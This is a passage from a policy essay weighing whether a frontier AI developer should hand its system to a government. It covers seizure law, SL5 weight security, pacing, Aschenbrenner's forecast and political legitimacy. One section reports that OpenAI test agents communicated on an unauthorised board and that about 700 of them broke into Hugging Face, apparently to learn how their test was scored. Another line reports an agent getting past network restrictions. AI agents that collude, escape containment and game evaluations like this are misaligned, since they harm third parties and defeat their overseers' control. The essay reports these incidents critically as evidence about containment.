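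Congress usually renews the Act, but Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The first lapse covered the Gulf War, when President George H. W. Bush relied on other statutes to give military orders priority. Parts of the Act have no expiry date, including the review of foreign takeovers and the power to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies. These agreements could matter for a handover because they give firms a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate at the government's request.

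A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The new limit might not protect an AI company for long, since presidents often declare national emergencies and can do so on their own authority.

### Seizure and compensation

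On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, though no statute authorised it. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and came from neither. Five years earlier Congress had considered giving the government power to seize plants in labour disputes and had declined. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

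An order to seize an AI company with no statute behind it would probably fail for the same reason, but an old law might supply the authority. Black noted that two statutes allowed the president to take property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One was the requisition title that has since lapsed. The other, part of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. It lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised for the armed forces and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses. Congress wrote it for factories that make "articles or materials", and a company could argue that a trained model is neither.

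If a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation, normally the market value. In a 1984 case about pesticide data Monsanto had submitted to regulators, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. The system's weights would probably qualify. But the right to compensation usually lets an owner claim money after the taking, not stop it.

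The cost to the state therefore depends on which decision rights it wants. Congress could pass a law letting the government veto a model's release and probably owe nothing, because courts rarely treat a limit on the use of property as a taking when the owner keeps most of its value. Taking the only copy of a leading developer's model could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for using the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying for them, but the Act no longer authorises seizure and the Constitution requires payment.

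### Secrecy and the atomic precedent

The president can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or controls it. So officials cannot simply classify a private company's weights, although they can require secrecy as a condition of a contract. A 1951 law lets the government order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, but AI companies rarely put their most valuable methods in patent applications, so the law would not cover those methods.

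Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act barred patents on atomic weapons and compensated the owners of any it revoked. It also restricted information about making weapons or fissionable material as soon as anyone thought of it, without officials having to classify it. The law even stopped the United States from sharing such information with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

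People who want a state monopoly on transformative AI can cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as proof that Congress may create one. The Act is weaker evidence of how easily Congress could take over an existing industry, because the government already owned the bomb plants. It had paid for them during the war and hired companies to run them, whereas the recipient of a frontier AI system would be taking it from investors, customers and staff. The monopoly also did not last. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, largely because it wanted a nuclear power industry.

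A similar law for AI would also have to define what was secret. Atomic scientists could single out fissionable material and weapon design, but AI researchers use many of the same methods for a customer-service model as for a system that can plan a cyberattack. A broad definition could make ordinary university research a crime.

### China and the United Kingdom

A Chinese developer would have few legal ways to resist the state. China's constitution lets the state take private property in the public interest, with compensation, and the 2010 defence mobilisation law lets it requisition civilian resources. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law, so a developer could not use the route the steel companies took in 1952. A voluntary transfer abroad would probably need official approval, since China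 restricts exports of some AI technologies. In 2020 it added content-recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok.

In an emergency, British ministers can take property, with or without compensation, under regulations made through the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Parliament must approve the regulations quickly, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Parliament can also pass a law in a single day, as it did in April 2025 to let ministers direct the Chinese-owned British Steel. Compensation for a permanent nationalization would have to satisfy human rights law. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or attach conditions to a sale of sensitive assets, including software and know-how, so a British company would not be free to choose a foreign recipient for its system. Google DeepMind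 is the obvious company to which these laws might apply, but its parent company is American, and a British law that applied to its London staff might not apply to model weights stored in the United States.

### Control by degrees

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, expects Washington to gain control of AI companies gradually and gives several reasons to doubt a full takeover. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead, the largest technology companies are worth too much to buy, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. Above all, Cheng and Katzke think the government could meet its security aims more cheaply.

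Cheng and Katzke describe thirteen sets of policy levers, each running from mild to severe.

| Area | Sets of levers | Mild form | Severe form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, a role in management, joint projects | Officials stationed inside the company, like inspectors at nuclear plants | Moving the company's teams into a federal agency |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing capacity | Reports on training runs and major customers | A ban on large training runs, or state ownership of computing clusters |
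| Security | Rules on staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment | Background checks and outside audits | Conscripted researchers, classified research, or an off switch held by an agency |
| Finance | Shareholdings, special taxes and profit rules | A minority stake | A complete buyout, as with the Conrail railway in 1976 |

They accept that the mildest levers are ordinary regulation and deserve another name. They leave the legal basis of each lever for later work, though the levers differ most in that respect. The government can already attach conditions to its own contracts, ask staff who handle classified work to obtain clearances, and limit many sales abroad. It would need new laws to license every large training run or to conscript researchers, and Congress would be very reluctant to pass a conscription law. A president can therefore use the milder levers alone but needs Congress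 for most of the severe ones.

In Cheng and Katzke's most severe scenario, set in 2035, the US government buys out a biotechnology startup whose AI can design viruses aimed at particular ethnic groups. It pays the shareholders the current valuation, moves the staff into a national agency and bans similar research elsewhere. A leading developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be much harder to buy, so the scenario is a poor guide to how the government would deal with one. Their other scenarios, in which the government restricts researchers' travel or puts officials on company boards, seem more likely for a company of that size.

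Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both hard and soft nationalization. He thinks they replace competition with political choices, and that broad taxes or general regulation could deal with the risks.

### Should a company offer before the state insists?

A developer that expects the state to take control has a reason to negotiate first. While it still has its staff, know-how and legal defences, it can ask for usage limits, money for safety research, protection for employees who raise concerns, and a say in who runs the project. A government that acts in a crisis may accept none of these. It would also take over a weaker company, since staff who resent a seizure are more likely to resign than staff who helped design the transfer. Greenblatt's point about officials adopting ready-made plans also favours moving early.

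The case for negotiating a handover depends on how likely the state is to force one. Suppose, for illustration, that a company scores keeping control at 100, a negotiated handover at 60 and a forced one at 20. Negotiating then beats waiting if the chance of a forced handover is above 50%.

The main objection to making an offer is that it makes compulsion more likely. It alerts officials who had not been paying attention and shows them that the company itself doubts whether it should hold the system. Karnofsky's warning that a government might respond by racing applies here too. Suppose the talks have an even chance of success, and the chance of compulsion is 70% if they fail. Making an offer then scores 52 on average, and the company should approach the government only if it already thinks compulsion is more than 60% likely. If the offer raised the risk further, that threshold would be higher.

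A company that hands its system over voluntarily usually cannot claim compensation beyond what the contract promises. Shareholders who might have blamed the government for a forced loss would have a better case against the directors if the company agreed to the transfer.

The government is unlikely to resort to full seizure, though, because that would probably require an act of Congress and a great deal of money. A developer has more reason to expect priority orders, export restrictions, conditions on contracts and informal pressure. Officials may not need a legal order if the company depends on the government for licences and large sales. The argument for acting before the government does is therefore strongest for a partial transfer, such as a veto over release or a secure site for testing. A company that gave up everything could lose much more than the government would have taken.

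A government's promises are also hard to enforce. In the 1980s federal regulators offered healthy savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones, and in 1989 Congress changed the rules. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government had to pay damages, but the banks did not get the old treatment back. If a company handed over its weights in return for a ban on domestic surveillance and a later administration ignored the ban, the company might win money if it could prove a loss, but a court would be unlikely to order the government to stop. The company could enforce the ban itself only if it had kept custody of the weights or some other technical means of cutting off access.

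## Would a government run, secure and pace the system better than the company?

A government that meant to keep its promises would still have to run the system, protect the weights and decide how fast to build the next model. Greenblatt doubted that officials in charge would go slowly. States have a longer record of running and guarding dangerous technology, but it is mixed.

### Running the system

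The US government has usually hired contractors, rather than relying on civil servants, to run its largest technical projects. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs largely through contractors. The Army paid for and owned the sites, the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Department of Energy still uses this arrangement, hiring contractors to run 16 of the 17 national laboratories it owns. The scientists at those 16 work for the contractor, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them, and the department can replace the contractor while keeping the site and most of the staff.

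Under this model, the government would own the weights and perhaps the building, and the developer would keep training models under contract. A handover would therefore change less inside the company than it sounds. This eases the problem jhallard described, because the people who know how to do the work would keep doing it. Comparing the state with the company is then partly a matter of comparing two supervisors for the same researchers.

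Supervision works best when both sides know the subject. The physicists who designed Hanford's first large reactor wanted about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers insisted on some 500 more as a margin. In September 1944 the extra channels kept the reactor running when an unexpected fission product began to absorb its neutrons. Later contractors did worse. In 2014 a drum of radioactive waste that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong sort of cat litter burst in an underground store in New Mexico, closing it for nearly three years. The Department of Energy declined to extend the Los Alamos operator's contract. With a transformative AI system, replacing the operator after an accident might be too late.

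The public bodies that know most about frontier AI are small. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test leading companies' models, but neither has trained a frontier model. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and AISI had about £66 million a year in 2025. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX for computing capacity costs $1.25 billion a month, which equals the American budget every six hours and the British one every two days. Both bodies may have grown since, but their budgets would have to grow more than a hundredfold to cover that contract.

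Governments also pay researchers much less than the top AI companies do. AISI has advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the ordinary US federal scale stops just short of $200,000, while Meta has offered some researchers tens of millions. Using contractors only partly closes this gap, because federal law caps the contractor pay that the government will reimburse at well under a million dollars a year. A state project would have to win an exemption from Congress or rely on staff who care more about the work than the money. Some researchers would put the work first, as the physicists at Los Alamos did in wartime, but those physicists weren't giving up company shares.

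The government is short of suitable computers too. El Capitan, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory's supercomputer for nuclear weapons work, topped the world ranking in late 2024 and draws about 30 megawatts. Elon Musk's AI business has Colossus 2, which draws about 946 megawatts, according to a September 2026 ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI.

A rich state might still be able to do the job. Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for defence, and the Manhattan Project grew from almost no workers to about 125,000 in two years. But a government that took custody next year would depend on the company to tell it what the system can do and whether it is safe.

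Governments have some resources that companies lack. According to Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, OpenAI wants a stronger federal safety institution that would draw on classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has already worked with the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. This kind of help requires access to the model but not ownership of it. Testing also takes time, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks. A veto over release would fix that without transferring the model's weights.

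### The safety rules a state project would need

The most detailed plan for running such a project safely is Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 paper, which takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development but covers how to limit the damage if it does. She sets out three priorities, though her abstract mentions four. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay willing to abandon the race if safe development looks impossible, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. She also proposes seven safety features, and the last column of the table compares each with what the US government already has.

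| Safety feature | What it would involve | Nearest existing equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities at regular intervals and after each large increase in computing power, and can send emergency warnings to the president | CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | Nuclear regulators' power to shut down a reactor |
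| Board oversight | Civilian experts, with powers from Congress, must approve larger models and new internal uses | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which can only recommend |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks compliance, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Inspectors general, who rarely know much about AI |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track foreign projects and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an internal coup | Intelligence agencies |
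| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that states obey a treaty limiting AI | Research on treaty monitoring at Sandia National Laboratories |
| Automated research plan | Fixed limits on how far AI systems may speed up their own development | None |

No government is known to have any of the seven in the form she describes, because none is known to run a project of this kind. The closest equivalents come from nuclear safety and intelligence, and the most important feature, the board, would have more power than its precedents. The Interim Committee, which advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945, heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members and could not bind anyone. Today's nuclear weapons board can require the Department of Energy to reply but not to obey.

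Companies could adopt most of these features without the state. A developer can let junior staff stop a training run, as Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it, and can keep its risk forecasters apart from the people whose work they judge. But a company cannot create a board with legal authority, and its directors can rewrite any rule they make. A state project therefore has an advantage only if Congress writes the rules first. If officials set up the project by contract during a crisis, its leaders could change the rules as easily as a company's directors could.

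Hastings-Woodhouse also accepts that her rules would slow the project down. Before each new stage, staff would have to give the board a structured argument, backed by evidence, that proceeding was safe, and she thinks nobody can yet write one for systems much more capable than today's. She estimates that if AI systems sped up research thirtyfold, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it, so she would cap the speed-up. A government that wanted the system quickly would find these rules the easiest to drop.

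### Keeping the weights safe

The case for state control is usually strongest on security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Typical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security products |
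| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights that stay on servers, and outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, and eight independent layers |

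RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other security levels, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to resist such operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

A state's top-priority attack is much larger than ordinary hacking. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with help from security staff at the leading companies, compares it to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a state has built up over decades. The attackers could use software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, tamper with equipment before delivery, read the faint signals that electronics give off, or bribe or threaten an engineer. RAND counted 38 ways of stealing model weights, and a strong defence against one does not stop the others.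 States also reuse their tools, so attacking one more target takes relatively few extra resources.

A company can improve its own security, but it can't carry out a government background investigation or arrest a spy. Thiergart and colleagues offer their five tiers of staff vetting as the best a private firm can manage, and leave open whether that is enough without classified contracts or new legal powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also gives state security agencies a role at the top of RAND's security level (SL) scale. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft standard, offered a personal guess in *Security* (2025) that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The companies may have improved since.

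Companies also have weak incentives to spend enough on security. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, points out that a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and that a firm that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes SL5 data centres that the government would own and outside partners would run, as with the national laboratories. He puts the cost at tens of billions of dollars, which is large for a security budget but small compared with what technology companies now spend on data centres.

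### What SL5 would cost in research speed

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow a company down, but the draft standard suggests where the delays would come from. The network would have no outside connection. Programs would need to be tested and digitally signed before they could run next to the weights, and new data would wait in quarantine. Each secure enclave that held the weights would have to fit inside one site, and larger transfers would travel on encrypted disks. Companies that train a single model across several distant sites might have to stop doing so.

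Thiergart thinks standard government methods would make matters worse. US clearances take too long, many of the best researchers are not American citizens, and she expects a "prohibitive" loss of productivity from telling each person only what they need to know. She also doubts that frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and culture. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

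Suppose SL5 cut a leading developer's research speed by a fifth while its rivals kept their pace. After 15 months the developer would be three months behind where it would otherwise have been, which is about the whole lead that Amodei describes among American companies. So a company has little reason to adopt SL5 first, and a state that required it of every developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

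Working behind an air gap might also become less of a burden over time. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own research. By then the most valuable use of a model may be inside the company, and AI systems doing the research would not have to commute to a secure site as human staff would. However, the company would lose revenue if it could not serve its best model to customers from inside the secure network, and whether it could was still an open problem when Thiergart spoke.

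### States also lose secrets

Owning the weights would not make a government good at guarding them. The Manhattan Project was highly secretive, and the Army read its scientists' mail, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. In 2015 the United States disclosed that hackers had taken the background investigation files of more than 21 million people, which it uses to decide whom to trust with secrets.

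The closest parallel to losing model weights is the loss of cyberweapons, which are also files that anyone can copy. From 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. Criminals and foreign states used one of them within months, including in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals. In 2017 WikiLeaks published a large set of the CIA's tools, and the agency's own review found that staff had shared administrator passwords. RAND lists both agencies, along with Google and Microsoft, among well-funded organisations that suffered severe breaches.

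Companies' record of protecting model weights is limited but somewhat better than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one earlier leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, but a leak need not involve theft, since a trusted recipient can pass on the file. The absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, because intrusions by capable states often go undetected for years.

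In the worst known company failure of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scoring them. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

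The incident counts heavily against OpenAI's containment. An SL5 network would make such a failure less likely, since its test environments would have no route to the internet. But the draft standard does not yet include measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI, and air gaps can be crossed, as American and Israeli malware showed at Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. A state laboratory would have to run the same dangerous tests, most likely with the same engineers and software, and moving them to a Department of Energy building would not by itself make them safer.

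Some secrets would be hard for either a government or a company to keep. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods that make models better, which people can pass on in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. A state, unlike a company, can threaten leakers with prison, but that threat didn't stop Klaus Fuchs from passing atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The state mainly adds intelligence about attackers, legal powers over staff and money for secure sites. A company could have all of these while keeping its decision rights, or while giving up only physical custody of the system. The security argument therefore supports a government-owned site much more strongly than it supports government control of what goes on inside it.

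### Slowing down

A state that is worse than the company at engineering and security could still be the right choice to control the system if it could stop the race. Merging the American developers into a single project would remove the inaction risk between them. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a key advantage, because one project could set a single list of danger thresholds for stopping work, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it.

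An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy let it lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic went further, dropping its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead. This is a reasonable choice for a company in a race, but a safety rule that weakens under competition does little to protect the public from the risks of that competition.

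A state can also restrain developers outside the project. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, most of them designed by Nvidia and made by Taiwan's TSMC. The largest data centres use as much power as a city, so they are hard to hide. A government could require companies to report them, along with large training runs and big foreign cloud orders, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes. It could then refuse chips or electricity to anyone who broke the rules. The president's disputed power over scarce goods under the Defense Production Act might also be used for this. Engineers have also proposed chips that need a licence to run, or that won't work in large clusters. Hastings-Woodhouse cites estimates that a prototype of one design would take about 18 months, and that developing and deploying such chips widely would take several years.

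Governments can use control of chips to restrain the next generation of models more effectively than the current one. Officials would struggle to recover chips already in use, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer of them. Chip controls are even less effective against foreign developers, who have their own governments. Still, no company has a comparable power.

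The argument shows that only a state could pace the whole field, but events in 2026 give little reason to think the present US government would want to. In September, Amodei called on the industry to pace frontier development, and Altman agreed. Trump replied that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and by the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. In December 2025 he had already agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, which loosened the export control that the pacing argument relies on.

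The companies did more to slow themselves. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended some of its training for two weeks, and in September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, it stopped most tool-using work with its most capable models. But it acted under heavy public pressure, and after its own systems had caused the trouble. Companies that ask for limits may also hope to hold back their rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was trailing, did not think the industry needed to slow down.

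The temporary restriction on Fable 5 in June shows that officials can be more cautious than the company when they see a specific danger. They seem much less willing to slow the whole field, where the danger is general and the economic cost is obvious. A different administration might decide otherwise. A handover would also outlast the administration that received it, so a company that transferred its system because it trusted one president would be giving it to the next one as well.

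A single project might even go faster. In 2024 an advisory commission to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. By the end of 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because of this, but the work continued. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the analysts who track foreign progress kept separate from the builders, because builders who want more money have a motive to exaggerate their rivals' strength.

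*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk that humans lose control of AI as high under both a US national project and today's lightly regulated competition. It rates a national project as better at keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other malicious users, but worse on war and the danger to democracy. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers at an institute that favours an international halt. But Barnett and Scher identify the weak point in the argument that a government would pace development better. Merging domestic competitors does nothing about foreign ones, and a government is likely to care more about those than a company does.

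Whether a government would pace the system better also depends on how much slowing is needed. IFP, a Washington think tank, calls automated AI research "paced" if it leaves time to make further automation safer, and accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. A government could improve on the present pace without stopping the field, but it would have to be ready to hold back a finished system for a few months while people tested it. The administration's 30-day voluntary review is a weak version of that.

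### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project

The best-known prediction that the state will take over anyway comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), published two months after OpenAI dismissed him, he argued that the US government would not let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the state, closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than to nationalization, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

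Aschenbrenner thought that only the state could protect superintelligence from an all-out espionage campaign, and that only a military-style chain of command could be trusted with something so dangerous. He also argued that a secure project would have a clear lead over China and could use some of it, perhaps several months, to make the system safe. Without security, the lead would vanish, leaving no time for that work. Aschenbrenner soon afterwards started an investment fund that bets on rapid AI progress, so he has a financial stake in part of this forecast, though that alone doesn't make it wrong.

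His predictions about investment and computing power have held up well. He projected about $500 billion a year of investment in AI by 2026, and a largest training cluster of around one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI. The Colossus 2 cluster has reached 946 megawatts. He also predicted that AI systems would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. That is true of examinations and a good deal of programming, but the prediction is too vague to score properly.

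Some of his other predictions are still open. He thought it strikingly plausible that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is 2028, which would make his prediction slightly early. He also predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese state within 12 to 24 months. That deadline passed in June 2026 with no public proof either way. Proof is unlikely to appear soon, since neither China nor the companies would have much reason to publish it.

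His essay's forecast of a government project is the part furthest from events so far. At the start of December 2026 Washington had a voluntary review of new models, a testing centre with a small budget, and a newly named "Super Intelligence Force", but no merged programme and no researchers at a secret site. His window for the project runs until the end of 2028, and a serious accident could change minds quickly. But he predicted investment by extending an existing trend, whereas he had to guess how politicians would behave, and in 2026 they mostly treated the race as a reason to leave the companies alone.

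Even if he is right about the date, the project might not be secure enough when it starts. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and expect a company to need up to six months to switch it on. A project that began in 2027 would probably spend its first year or more, when he expects the most dangerous work, at sites that a determined foreign state could still break into.

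## Would control by a state be more legitimate than control by a company?

Even if a company were better than any ministry at running its AI system, keeping it secure and setting the pace of its development, many people would still say that it had no right to make those decisions for everyone else. Their objection is about legitimacy, which can mean either the right to decide for others or acceptance by the people affected.

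### Two senses of legitimacy

Political philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" to mean the right to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes an influential account by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke thought that people start out with authority over themselves, and that a government gains the right to rule them only if they consent to transfer that authority. Obedience alone does not give it that right. He also thought a government loses the right if it oversteps moral limits that even consent cannot remove.

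The German sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate if the people living under it accepted its authority, whether out of respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its laws. He thought belief in a regime's legitimacy made a social order more stable than self-interest or habit could.

A recipient could have legitimacy in one sense and lack it in the other. A one-party state may be widely accepted even though its citizens never had a real chance to refuse it. An elected government may take control of an AI system lawfully, yet half the country may think the government stole it.

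Legitimacy in either sense is different from governing well. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes a just order in an improper way is still illegitimate, and the same would apply to a company that governed wisely. The philosopher Joseph Raz's view is more favourable to a company. He thinks an authority is justified if people do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. A developer's engineers may well know best whether their model is safe to release. But Raz's test would give them authority only over questions they understand better than other people do, and they have no special insight into how much risk the public should accept or who should share the gains.

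### The missing mandate

The argument for a handover starts from the fact that shareholders or trustees, not the public, choose a developer's directors. If the company builds a transformative system, the directors will decide what chance of losing control is worth taking, which values to train into the system, who may use it and how quickly it displaces workers. These decisions would bind people who never bought the product, including some who object to it. Citizens of a democracy can at least vote out a government that decides badly.

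A defender of the companies could reply that businesses have always made decisions that affect outsiders. Drug companies choose which diseases to work on, and few people think voters should elect their boards. The law sets limits, and companies choose freely within them. This argument works well for today's chatbots but gets weaker as systems become more powerful, because the law usually responds to a harmful product after the harm, and a loss of human control might leave nobody able to respond.

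The argument supports giving someone with a public mandate the final say, but not necessarily custody of the system. A legislature could give a regulator a veto over training and release while the company kept the weights. To justify transferring custody as well, supporters have to argue that regulators could not control the system, or could not act fast enough, without holding it.

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

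Elected representatives might not control an AI system that is handed to the state. It could go to an executive agency that answers to the president, or to a secret programme that most legislators have never heard of.

The Manhattan Project was a programme of that kind. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that officials told them very little. These leaders helped pass its funding as part of the Army's budget, and other members voted for it without knowing its purpose. In 1943 the secretary of war asked Harry Truman, who was running a Senate investigation into wartime spending, to stop looking into the plutonium works at Hanford, and Truman agreed. He became vice president in January 1945 but learned what the project was for only after President Roosevelt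 died in April. Less than four months later the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

Secrecy is easier to justify in wartime. An elected president had approved the Manhattan Project, and leaders of both parties knew something about it. Congress also reasserted itself quickly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint congressional committee and required the new civilian commission to keep the committee fully informed. But by then the government had decided to build the bomb and use it. If the most important choices about a transformative AI system come in its first year or two, a legislature that learns about them afterwards will be too late to influence them.

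Companies are secretive too, and a developer can run a model internally for months before the public hears of it. However, a congressional committee can summon its executives, a lawsuit can force it to produce documents, and an employee who talks to a journalist usually risks their career but not prison. In a classified programme, an employee who did the same could go to prison, and the government could ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. A handover to a secret programme might therefore leave elected representatives knowing less than they do now, while a handover to a civilian agency with a duty to report would leave them knowing more.

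### The other 95.8%

Even an American project that hid nothing from Congress would answer only to Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population. People in Nigeria or Indonesia would bear the same risk from a misaligned system but would have no vote, so in Locke's terms they would not have consented to the project.

The objection does not by itself favour the company, because states routinely impose risks on foreigners, through nuclear weapons and carbon emissions for example, and a developer's directors have no mandate from Nigerians either. But Bostrom argues that company ownership could be more representative, provided that people all over the world can buy the shares. His proposal, open global investment, would keep AI development in companies, under government rules, and encourage foreigners and their governments to invest. He supports the claim with a calculation.

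### Bostrom's comparison of inequality

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally people hold something. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 if one person holds everything. It is calculated from the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total held by everyone up to each point in a ranking of the world's people from those who hold least to those who hold most. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

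For a nationalized American project, Bostrom assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and that nobody else has any. The curve then stays at zero for the first 95.8% of humanity and rises in a straight line to 100% over the last 4.2%. The area under it is a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, so B is 0.021 and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B, or about 0.96.

Nobody has precisely measured the Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership, so Bostrom estimates it. He starts with the coefficient for all wealth, about 0.89, and raises it to between 0.90 and 0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 54% of listed shares but only about 35% of total wealth. Even 0.92 is lower than the 0.96 for nationalization, so he concludes that open investment would spread money and influence more equally. He thinks the true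 gap is wider, partly because American citizens would not really have equal influence over a state project, and partly because governments would tax the companies' profits and spend the money on the public.

The result depends heavily on which country does the nationalizing. On Bostrom's assumptions, the coefficient is 1 minus the country's share of the world's population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a project that all Chinese citizens owned equally would score about 0.83, much better than Bostrom's estimate for shareholders worldwide. Yet few people who worry about legitimacy would call a Chinese state project the fairest choice. The United States, the European Union and Japan together have about 11% of the world's people and would score about 0.89, slightly better than the shareholder estimate. This fits the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,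 an NPT for AI* that a project shared by the United States and its allies could be more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state.

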